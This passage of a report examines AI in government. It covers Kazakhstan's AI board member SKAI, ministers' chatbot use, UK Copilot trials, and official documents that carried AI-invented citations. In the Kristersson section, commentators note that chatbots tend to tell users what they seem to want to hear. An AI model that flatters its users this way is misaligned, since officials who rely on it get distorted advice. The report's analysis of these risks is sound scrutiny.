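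This target goes further than the cabinet seat, where AI only advises. In the services that reach the target, AI could make decisions itself, perhaps on thousands of routine cases that no minister ever sees. The government will also assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. That gives them a reason to use AI whether or not it suits the task, and perhaps a reason not to be seen rejecting its advice.

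### SKAI, the digital board member

On 26 September 2025 Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that manages the country's national companies. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs the board. Kanat Sharlapayev, an aide to the president, had just left the board. A few days later the fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana.

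SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Marabai reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* that Kazakhstan created the model with Kai-Fu Lee, head of the AI company 01.ai, and that its developers say it outperforms ChatGPT and Gemini in Kazakh. That would help with reading Kazakh documents, but it does not show that the model can judge an investment. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, so that board papers stay in the country.

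Officials describe SKAI's training only in general terms. Samruk-Kazyna says that the system analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) says that staff uploaded all board documents from 2008 onward and that SKAI "was trained accordingly". SKAI may search this archive when someone asks a question, in which case it can point to the old decision it relied on. Or the developers may have used the archive to adjust the model's weights, which would make the source of a recommendation hard to trace.

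A system trained on an archive of decisions mostly learns what the board chose, rather than which choices worked. Fergana News, an outlet covering Central Asia, notes that the fund has drawn constant criticism for opaque procurement and unqualified appointments, and that Tokayev ordered a review in 2022. A model that learned to imitate decisions from those years could repeat the same practices.

The fund announced SKAI as an independent member. Independent directors are supposed to have no ties to the company, so that they can question its managers. SKAI is not independent in this sense. It carries the fund's name, runs on a subsidiary's computer and depends on people to give it papers and instructions, and management can reconfigure it. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that outsiders would never learn how the people instructing SKAI word its prompts, which he called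 "a kind of corporate quasi–state secret".

The fund Samruk-Kazyna seems to count the AI system SKAI as a board member but not as an independent director. In December 2025, Samruk-Kazyna (2025) reported eight board members, four of them independent. Seven of the eight were people, so SKAI must be the eighth, but all four independent directors were people. The fund's web page *Board of Directors* lists SKAI simply as a member. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) counted "eight people" in *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025).

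### Does SKAI's vote count?

Kazakhstan's company law appears to rule out an AI director. Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) quotes Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies, under which only a natural person can sit on a board. A special law governs Samruk-Kazyna, but the general company law applies wherever the special law has no rule.

When an association of minority shareholders asked about this, the fund cited Article 8 of the special law, which says that the sole shareholder elects the board's chairperson and members. Unicase replies that the article specifies who elects the board but not who is eligible to serve on it. If the article overrode the company law, the government could presumably also elect another company to the board, which Kazakhstan's domestic law does not otherwise allow. Unicase's reading seems stronger. No court seems to have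 ruled on the question, so the vote rests on the shareholder's decision, and its legal force is doubtful.

Unicase is more concerned about the board's later decisions than about the appointment itself. The board approves large bond issues, large new debts and the purchase or sale of major stakes in other companies. Under Article 58, a director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it in court if the board broke the rules of procedure. A shareholder can do the same if the decision harmed the shareholder's interests or the company's. Such a lawsuit looks unlikely because the government is the only shareholder, and it elected SKAI and chose the other directors. Neither route is open to investors who hold only the fund's bonds, and Unicase advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision.

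The board often votes by absentee ballot instead of meeting, and it needs enough valid ballots for a quorum. Unicase asks who would sign SKAI's ballot, since the law forbids directors to delegate their duties. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from the fund's annual report, the board held 21 meetings in 2025, five of them in person. SKAI took part in six of the seven held after its election, so it took part in at least one by ballot even if all five in-person meetings fell in that period. The number is probably higher, because three of the seven took place in the last days of December. The fund has not explained who filled in SKAI's ballots.

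The influence of SKAI's vote depends on how many people are on the board. In autumn 2025 there were six, so SKAI could have broken a three–three tie. A seventh, Yerbolat Dossayev, was elected on 20 December. If all seven people vote, they cannot tie, so SKAI cannot carry a proposal that most of them reject. It can only turn a four–three majority into a four–four tie, which would block the proposal unless the chairman has a casting vote. But Dossayev attended none of the three December meetings, so SKAI may still have been able to break ties until the end of the year.

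A company can avoid the legal difficulty by not giving the system a vote. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi made its AI system, Aiden Insight, an observer on its board in 2024. The system can follow the discussion and offer analysis, but no decision depends on whether it counts as a director. Little would be lost if SKAI also became an observer, and the fund would no longer have to defend the system's votes.

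### What SKAI has done so far

The first meeting with SKAI reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. After Bektenov stressed the need to support domestic producers, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from them had risen by 75 per cent on the same period of 2024, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also forecast that the fund would far exceed its purchasing plan for the year because of an order for locomotives. The prime minister's office did not report any questions, objections or votes from SKAI.

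Someone with a spreadsheet could have produced these numbers. One of the published comparisons also looks wrong, since it lists fewer contracts than producers in 2024 (414 contracts with 516 producers), but 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025. Someone may have made the mistake while writing or translating the press release. The same release praises the accuracy of SKAI's analysis, which nobody appears to have checked.

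The annual report lists SKAI's attendance but not how any director voted, so SKAI could have dissented without the public knowing. The report also describes the board as using AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations, which sounds more like a staff role than a director's. SKAI has no seat on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee, where directors examine matters before the full board votes.

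Later evidence is even thinner. The official account of an August 2026 board meeting, carried in Kazpravda's *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), again covers purchases from domestic producers but does not mention SKAI, though this does not prove SKAI was absent. The fund now also uses the name "SKAI" for a wider set of AI tools across its companies, as Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* describes, so news of SKAI's progress may have nothing to do with the board.

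*Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reported Kassymbek's appointment as head of the fund on 1 December 2026, along with President Tokayev's call for major reform. Tokayev wants a reform and a performance review of the fund by the end of March 2027, with an emphasis on digital technology and AI, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. The review would be a natural occasion to publish how SKAI has voted and whether it ever disagreed with the chairman.

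### Romania's Ion and a comparison

Romania announced a government AI adviser before either country did. In March 2023 Prime Minister Nicolae Ciucă introduced Ion as his honorary adviser. Romanian researchers had built it to gather citizens' opinions from social media and its own website and summarise them for the government. Ciucă left office that June. It is unclear what happened to Ion afterwards, and there seems to be no public record of a decision that relied on its summaries.

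| | Emirati cabinet system | SKAI | Ion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Advisory member (announced for January 2026); Cabinet AI Advisor (September 2026) | Board member, first announced as independent | Honorary adviser to the prime minister |
| Power | Recommends on each subject; no vote announced | One vote, of doubtful legal force | Summarises public opinion; no vote |
| Legal basis | Prime minister's announcement; cabinet approval of the Advisor | Election by the government as sole shareholder, despite a company law that admits only natural persons | Prime minister's announcement |
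| Supplier | No public record | The fund, using Alem LLM on Kazakhtelecom's computer | Romanian researchers |
| Published record | Descriptions of its tasks; no advice or minutes | Attendance for 2025 and figures from one meeting; no votes or dissents | No known advice behind a decision |

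## How do ministers and civil servants use chatbots?

Most of the advice governments get from AI comes from systems that hold no official post. Officials ask chatbots to explain terms, summarise meetings and draft briefings, and a few politicians have said they also ask for opinions. Some of the best evidence comes from Britain, where a journalist obtained a minister's chatbot records and several departments measured how their staff used AI.

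### What Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT

In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the website PoliticsHome that he often used ChatGPT to learn where an innovation came from and who was behind it. Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for New Scientist, then used freedom of information law to request Kyle's whole ChatGPT history from his department.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a request to export Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history. Its reply, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), explained that the history mixed personal and official chats, and that separating them would cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. But it offered to release a plain text copy of the official chats if someone asked for that instead. Someone sent a request in those words the same day, and the department released the records a month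 later, according to the department's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The two requests covered much the same conversations, since the department had never considered the personal ones disclosable. The first failed largely because of its wording and the file format it implied.

Most of the questions journalists picked out are mundane. Kyle asked for definitions of "quantum" and "digital inclusion", and which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience. ChatGPT suggested The Infinite Monkey Cage and The Naked Scientists. He also asked why small businesses in Britain were slow to adopt AI, which is closer to policy. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* quotes an answer that lists "limited awareness and understanding", regulatory and ethical concerns, and a lack of government support. A trade association might have given the same list,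 but a minister who starts from it may ask his officials about awareness and funding before he asks whether small firms have much use for AI.

In *What's been advising government on 'AI' policy?*, the London Freelance Branch of the National Union of Journalists asked whether Kyle should have declared a conflict of interest, because he was asking ChatGPT how to spread the use of products like ChatGPT. The question is reasonable for any supplier's advice, though nothing in the published answer reads like a sales pitch. A government spokesperson replied that Kyle did use the technology, as the cabinet minister responsible for AI, but that this did not replace the comprehensive advice he received from officials.

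The records cannot confirm or refute that reply. The software developer Simon Willison defended Kyle's use of ChatGPT, although he criticised one question as poorly considered. He also pointed out that the logs do not show how far Kyle relied on the answers (Willison (2025), in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*). Finding out would require comparing the chats with what Kyle later asked his officials to do.

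### Ulf Kristersson's second opinions

Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, seems to use chatbots for something closer to advice. In August 2025 he told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French service, "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He gave two examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He added that his colleagues also used AI in their daily work, according to Mothership's *Swedish prime minister roasted for using ChatGPT 'quite often' for 2nd opinion* (2025).

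PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* collects the objections. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that the more the prime minister relied on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence in it. She also wanted guaranteed reliability, which no adviser, human or AI, could offer. Her warning about overconfidence is stronger, because a prime minister who gets forty good answers to easy questions has learned little about how the tool handles hard ones but will probably trust it more.

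Signe Krantz wrote in the newspaper Aftonbladet that chatbots tend to write what the user seems to want, and asked why Kristersson did not go to his large staff of experts instead. The consultant Jakob Ohlsson was more worried about what Kristersson typed in. Kristersson's press secretary had said that he used AI as a "sounding board" and gave it no security-sensitive information (Arbiterz's *We Did Not Vote AI*). Ohlsson thought this inadequate, because an analyst could work out the government's strategy from small clues, all of them stored on American companies' servers.

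Kristersson's staff can check the chatbot's answer to his first question, "what have others done?", against the laws of other countries. His second question, whether to do the opposite, is a sensible precaution against flattery because it invites the chatbot to disagree. But to ask it, he has to tell the chatbot what the government is thinking, which is what Ohlsson fears. Using a French service keeps some of these exchanges off American servers but doesn't solve the rest of the problem.

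Tobias Wikström defended Kristersson in a Dagens industri editorial, saying the prime minister of course understood he could not trust the answers. PC Gamer's writer wondered why anyone would then bother to ask. One reason is that an objection can be useful whoever raises it, as long as the reader checks it before acting. Whether busy people check is uncertain. That same month, Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, apologised for using a false AI-generated quotation in a speech (OECD, *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, 2025).

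Kristersson remains in office. Cole (2026) reports in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* that parliament confirmed him for a second term on 30 November 2026.

### From 12,000 responses to one briefing

The British government calls its set of AI tools for civil servants Humphrey, after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the wily official in the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* lists four tools. Redbox helps prepare briefings, Parlex analyses decades of parliamentary debates, and Lex does legal research. Consult processes responses to public consultations, in which the government invites written comments on a proposal. Analysing one consultation by hand takes months and costs about £100,000.

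These tools differ in detail, but they usually follow steps like these. Suppose a transport ministry proposes to end cash fares on buses and receives 12,000 responses.

1. Staff combine web forms, emails and letters into one file. If 5,000 people sent the same campaign letter against the plan, someone has to decide whether to count it 5,000 times or once. If the other 7,000 favour the plan by 4,500 to 2,500, this choice alone moves opposition from about 63 per cent to 36 per cent.
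2. The software feeds the responses to a language model in batches, perhaps 60 batches of 200, and asks for the points that recur. Thirty people have written that they pay cash so that an abusive partner cannot trace their journeys. That is one mention in every second batch, so the model may never list it.
3. The model merges the lists into perhaps twenty themes. If the point about abuse has survived, it may now be part of "privacy", alongside complaints about advertising. Officials can correct the themes cheaply here because the list is short, but they will not notice what is missing from it.
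4. The model assigns each response to one or more themes. A disability charity's forty-page submission may become one entry under "access", with the same weight as a one-line comment. A sarcastic response may end up on the wrong side.
5. The software counts the entries and displays them on a dashboard. The percentages look like a poll, but they describe only the people who chose to respond.
6. An official turns the dashboard into a short briefing, possibly with more help from AI. The minister reads that most respondents opposed the plan, mainly because of access and privacy, and never hears about the thirty.

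People who analyse responses by hand also merge themes and overlook rare points, and they get tired after the first thousand responses. Software can apply one set of themes to every response and rerun the analysis overnight if officials change the set. So AI could well produce a better summary than the old method. The risk is that, with a faster and cheaper analysis, nobody will have read many of the original responses.

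When Rishi Sunak was prime minister, the government announced trials of AI tools to analyse comments on policy documents and draft answers to parliamentary questions, and said that a human would always check the results (Nover, in *Britain’s AI test-drive*). How well this protects against the losses above depends on what the human reads. Checking only that the summary is clearly written would catch almost none of them. Even reading 300 of the 12,000 responses at random would have an almost 50% chance of missing all thirty people who mentioned abuse. Officials would do better to read the responses that don't fit any theme well, and to read submissions from organisations in full.

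### What the Copilot trials measured

British departments have also tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language-model assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the largest trial. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations in that trial, did its own study over the same months, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions followed in January 2026 with *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

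| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 September to 31 December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Participants | 20,000 staff in 12 organisations | 1,000 licence holders, about 70% volunteers and 30% random picks | 3,549 staff, with a focus on central office roles |
| Method | Survey near the end (7,115 replies), usage records, focus groups | One-week task diary (32% response), interviews, observed tasks | Survey of users (1,716 replies), comparison survey, interviews |
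| Time | 26 minutes saved per day | Small savings on most tasks; scheduling and image-making took longer | 19 minutes saved per day |
| Other results | 82% did not want to go back to working without it | 72% satisfied; no evidence of higher productivity | Higher job satisfaction and perceived quality of work than among non-users |

The cross-government result sounds much better than the business department's, and much of the difference comes from the questions staff were asked. The Government Digital Service asked staff to estimate the average time they saved each day by choosing a band, from under five minutes to more than an hour. It counted each band as its midpoint, except the top one, which it counted as 60 minutes. The business department asked people to record each task, how long it took with Copilot and a guess at how long it would have taken without. If they threw the output away,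 or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted all the time spent as a loss.

Suppose an official spends ten minutes on a briefing note with Copilot and thinks it would have taken thirty by hand. Under the business department's method, that counts as a saving of twenty minutes, or a loss of ten if she finds the note useless and starts again. When asked in December about her average day, she may remember the useful notes better than the useless ones.

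The correction can also understate the benefits. A summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up counts as pure loss, even if an absent colleague finds it valuable. This could matter quite a lot, because transcribing or summarising meetings was the most common use in the diaries, with 234 of 1,424 recorded cases.

The people who answered the cross-government survey were probably also keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2 per cent said they had not used it at all, whereas usage records show that about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month.

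Saving time also does not necessarily mean getting more done. Someone who finishes an email early may spend the time on harder work, an extra check or nothing in particular. The business department found no evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement either. But it interviewed only six of those colleagues, so it could easily have missed a modest gain. The two studies are compatible if Copilot saves some time on written tasks and departments have not yet turned that time into more or better work.

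In a written statement on 2 June 2025, ministers called the cross-government findings "eye-opening" and the methodology "robust" (UK Parliament, 2025). The business department's study, which was less positive, came out in August.

The work and pensions department improved on the cross-government design by surveying non-users. Users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher. However, Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes that the department did not assign licences at random and took no measurements before the trial. People who were already happier may have been more likely to get a licence. The 19-minute saving, also reported in *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026), should be treated as an estimate for office staff at headquarters, not for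 staff at benefits counters.

For advice to ministers, the minutes saved matter less than some of the trials' less prominent findings. In the cross-government trial, policy teams said Copilot had trouble with nuance and with sources that contained several contrasting opinions, as public consultations typically do. Participants who built Copilot agents to work from a folder of files found that the agents struggled to identify which documents an answer had come from. In the business department, people reported invented information and varied in how carefully they checked the output. Their diaries recorded 114 uses of Copilot to draft a report or briefing, the uses most likely to influence a decision. None of the trials tracked whether such a draft changed a decision. The models behind these tools have since improved a great deal, so the complaints from 2024 may no longer hold to the same degree.

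### Officials' own accounts

Trials of chatbots cover staff who have permission to use them. Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others who work with AI in the British public sector, and also heard about staff who use chatbots without permission. The interviews, reported in *Fault Lines* (2026), focused more on local councils than on central ministries.

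Participants said that council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" and "unsafely", and that some pasted internal case notes into it. National guidance from 2024 had told civil servants never to put sensitive or personal information into such tools. One participant said that significantly more than a thousand people a month used ChatGPT through the council's network. The paper cites a Local Government Association finding that 95 per cent of councils use or are exploring generative AI. It later gives the same percentage for council staff, which looks like a mistake, since a council can explore AI with only a handful of employees.

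Staff had several reasons to keep quiet about using AI. They had no formal training, so they taught themselves. One participant described the official policy as long-winded, full of jargon and "buried somewhere", and others said colleagues feared AI would take their jobs. In services for children with special educational needs, interviewees thought official caution made matters worse, because people who had no approved tool used an unapproved one. If they are right, strict rules without a good alternative reduce managers' knowledge of AI use much more than they reduce the use itself.

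One participant described a near miss. A social worker had used Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different" from what the assessment said. She noticed because she read it. Otherwise, the participant said, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan. This is a second-hand account of one case, and it does not reveal what the error was or how often such things happen. Still, the social worker could catch the mistake because she knew the assessment. A manager who received only the summary would have had nothing to compare it with, and a minister is nearly always in the manager's position. (How officials respond when AI advice is wrong is the subject of experiments that come later.)

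Meanwhile, governments are encouraging more use of AI. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026). Sweden's government has instructed some agencies to increase their use. When Malin Östh, a Left Party member of parliament, asked whether agencies with very sensitive data had the competence for this, the minister for public administration replied that not using AI also carried risks. The minister warns in Finansdepartementet's *Förutsättningar för ökad AI-användning inom offentlig sektor* (2026) that if Sweden falls behind, other countries may decide how AI develops and which values shape it. This warning is as much a reason to build competence as to use more AI, and it leaves open how the agencies Östh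 asked about would acquire that competence.

### Why informal use is hard to see

Kazakhstan's state fund publishes which board meetings its AI member attended, but no one keeps a similar record of when politicians use ChatGPT. The public knows that Kyle and Kristersson use chatbots because both men told journalists. A more discreet politician could use one every day without anyone outside the office finding out.

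Records of chatbot use may not exist even when people know to ask for them. By April 2025 thousands of civil servants were using Redbox, but departments told New Scientist that they did not retain the prompts. Jon Baines, a data protection specialist at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, was surprised that the government could not retrieve them (Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025)). So the journalist could read a minister's conversations with a commercial chatbot, but apparently not conversations with the government's own tool. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that earlier requests for ministers' web searches failed because a search does not produce new information.

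When an official edits a paragraph that Copilot suggested in Word, the finished briefing does not show which sentences came from the model, and the official may not remember. By contrast, the Emirati cabinet's AI adviser produces a separate recommendation, which ministers can recognise as AI advice even if the public never sees it.

Disclosure rules reveal little about how ministers and civil servants use chatbots. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions, using data up to September 2025, and found that fewer than one in five require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems. Such a rule would normally reveal that a ministry has bought Copilot, but not that a minister's adviser asked it which of two policies to recommend.

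## What happens when AI-written text reaches official documents?

Officials' use of chatbots leaves so little trace that the public often learns about it only when something goes wrong in a finished document. The usual sign is a hallucination, a statement that a language model made up but that reads like fact, such as a reference to a book nobody wrote. The cases below, from 2025 and 2026, show errors and weak checking. Ordinary malfunction, careless instructions and hurried review can explain everything known to have gone wrong, so nothing in these cases points to a misaligned system.

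| Case | Was AI use admitted? | What went wrong | Who noticed | What changed | Who bore the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Yes | Invented sources, false court quotation | A university researcher | References corrected, findings kept | Deloitte, which repaid part of its fee |
| US children's health report | No, only inferred | Seven sources that seem not to exist | Journalists | References corrected, substance kept | Nobody, as far as is known |
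| US Veterans Affairs contract review | Yes, by the programmer | Wrong contract values, doubtful labels | Journalists with leaked code | Staff corrected values, according to the programmer | Possibly contractors who lost work |
| US Transportation rules | Not publicly; known from internal records and staff | No known error | Not applicable | Nothing known | Nobody so far |
| South Africa's AI policy | Yes | At least six invented sources | An outside organisation and journalists | Whole draft withdrawn | Two suspended officials |
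| South Africa's immigration white paper | The department blamed AI | 102 untraceable references | Journalists published the count | Reference list withdrawn, positions kept | Two suspended officials |

### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

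Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance has released. DEWR had agreed to one use, analysing the system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own chatbot, MyAssist, for two "publishing related tasks", shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the footnotes. For the footnotes, they entered the source list and draft citations with a prompt to complete the citations according to a style guide.

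Using a language model to fill gaps in footnotes probably seemed like clerical work, but a model can supply a plausible title as easily as the correct one. Deloitte's report for DEWR cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte's reviewers had corrected some of the AI's errors, but neither they nor DEWR caught the rest before DEWR published the report.

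Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors and alerted the media. DEWR received a journalist's questions on 22 August and asked Deloitte for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause. Deputy secretary Tania Rishniw disputed this in correspondence that DEWR released, writing that Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations" but had never told her department that AI had caused the errors.

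Rishniw asked for the last instalment back. Deloitte repaid just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, as CFO Dive reported. In a formal apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte corrected the references and the court summary, and said the changes did not affect its findings. It also added a note about the tool that had analysed the code, but its list of changes includes no such note about the tools that had produced the false references. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. By then Deloitte had faced similar criticism in Canada over fabricated or inaccurate citations in a $1.6 million health report for Newfoundland and Labrador (OECD, *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny*,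 2025).

### The health report with missing studies

Nobody has admitted using AI for the "Make America Healthy Again" report, which a US government commission published on 22 May 2025. The commission, chaired by health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., examined why chronic disease has risen among American children. Its report had 522 footnotes.

According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Fake Studies*, reporters from the news site NOTUS spent five days going through the citations in the "Make America Healthy Again" report. They found dozens of broken links and seven sources that do not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was surprised to learn that the report listed her as first author of a study of adolescent anxiety. The original investigation appears in Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025).

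The White House called the reference errors in the MAHA report "formatting issues" and did not confirm any use of AI, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected*. The errors suggest AI use because language models often attach a real researcher's name to a plausible title in a real journal, and people who misremember a source rarely make that kind of mistake. A careless or dishonest person could still have made these errors, so AI use is likely but unproven.

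On 29 May, the commission issued a corrected version that removed three of the purported papers. NTD's *MAHA Report Updated After Nonexistent Citations Found* (2025) quotes the official position that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". No official is known to have faced a penalty.

### The "munchable" contracts

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, AI output went into a list of contracts to consider cancelling. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined in March 2025 from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. On his second day, he finished the first version of a tool, coded with AI help, that used OpenAI models to label inessential contracts "MUNCHABLE".

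The tool gave the models only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. ProPublica, which obtained the code from a source, found that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases. Experts blamed some of the errors on outdated models, which were the only ones Lavingia could get through the VA.

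The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that other people made the decisions, that humans reviewed every termination, and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA also said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

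It is unclear how thorough these reviews were. Employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters, about two short sentences. If conditions were similar later, a reviewer who disagreed with a label would have had little chance to explain why.

DOGE dismissed Lavingia after he gave a magazine interview about his work, so his departure is little evidence of accountability for the tool. Senators called for a federal watchdog to investigate the cancellations, and lawmakers accused the administration of continuing to "stonewall" their requests for details, ProPublica reported.

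### Rules in twenty minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation intended to use Google's Gemini to draft federal regulations, citing internal records and interviews with six employees. An employee briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department did not comment.

At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations and that their job would be to proofread. He entered some keywords, and the model produced what looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

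DOT's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft rule ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini producing the first version within 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. Speed has value because some rules take years to write, and an outdated safety rule can also hurt people. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, with a lot of scepticism. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted DOT's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

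The presenter reportedly described most of a rule's preamble as "word salad", but agencies use the preamble to explain why they chose the rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation fails. Officials who settle on a rule first and then let Gemini write the explanation may give reasons that are true but had nothing to do with the decision. By August 2026, former federal officials were warning that courts could overturn actions that involved AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

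### South Africa's two policies

South Africa withdrew a national policy on AI because it contained invented references. Scroll.in describes this as the first time a government has withdrawn a document because of AI hallucinations.

The cabinet approved the draft AI policy, and the communications department published it for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft was 86 pages long and had 67 references. On 24 April, Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the text, and the next day News24 reported that the draft contained at least six fictitious sources. Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April, and SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue".

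The department suspended two officials, who acknowledged that ChatGPT had been used in editing. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that they had not disclosed this earlier. The department's director-general traced the references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish, but she would not confirm that the fictitious ones came from it. If they did, a hallucination may have passed from one country's documents into another's.

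Whatever their origin, the false references got through internal review and a cabinet decision. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," Malatsi said (Whitehead, 2026). A reviewer who checked twenty of the 67 references at random would have had about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six false ones.

Members of parliament asked whether two officials could be the whole explanation. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He appointed seven unpaid experts to review the draft and check its references, but the department will still write it. A new version was due in January 2027, but the public will not see it before March, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026).

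Within a week of the first withdrawal, the Department of Home Affairs suspended two senior officials after apparent hallucinations turned up in the reference list of its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the cabinet had also approved. News24 could not trace 102 of the 148 references, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (2026). Home Affairs hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, iAfrica reported.

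Home Affairs withdrew the reference list but kept the white paper's policy positions. The white paper therefore survived with about 69 per cent of its references in doubt, although a document with perhaps 9 per cent in doubt did not survive. According to AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1548*, the department argued that the body of the paper never cited the references. That is a fair reason to keep the text, but it is strange that somebody attached 148 references to a policy that did not use them.

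### Slant leaves nothing false to find

Deloitte, the American health commission and Home Affairs all said that the substance of their documents was unaffected. They may be right, but a conclusion that survives the loss of its sources was probably not based on them. It may have been based on other good evidence, or the writers may have decided on it first and added references later, and readers cannot tell which from a corrected bibliography.

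An invented citation is comparatively easy to catch because it names a specific source. A reader can search for a cited book without knowing the subject and, if in doubt, ask the supposed author. Crawford confirmed that she had not written the two books. The links in the Emirati drafting system are similarly easy to check.

A slanted choice of evidence is harder to detect. Suppose every one of the health report's 522 footnotes had led to a real study, accurately quoted, but the report had left out most of the research that pointed the other way. NOTUS would have found nothing false in its five days of checking. To discover the slant, someone would have had to search the literature themselves and compare the results with the bibliography, which takes expertise and could take months.

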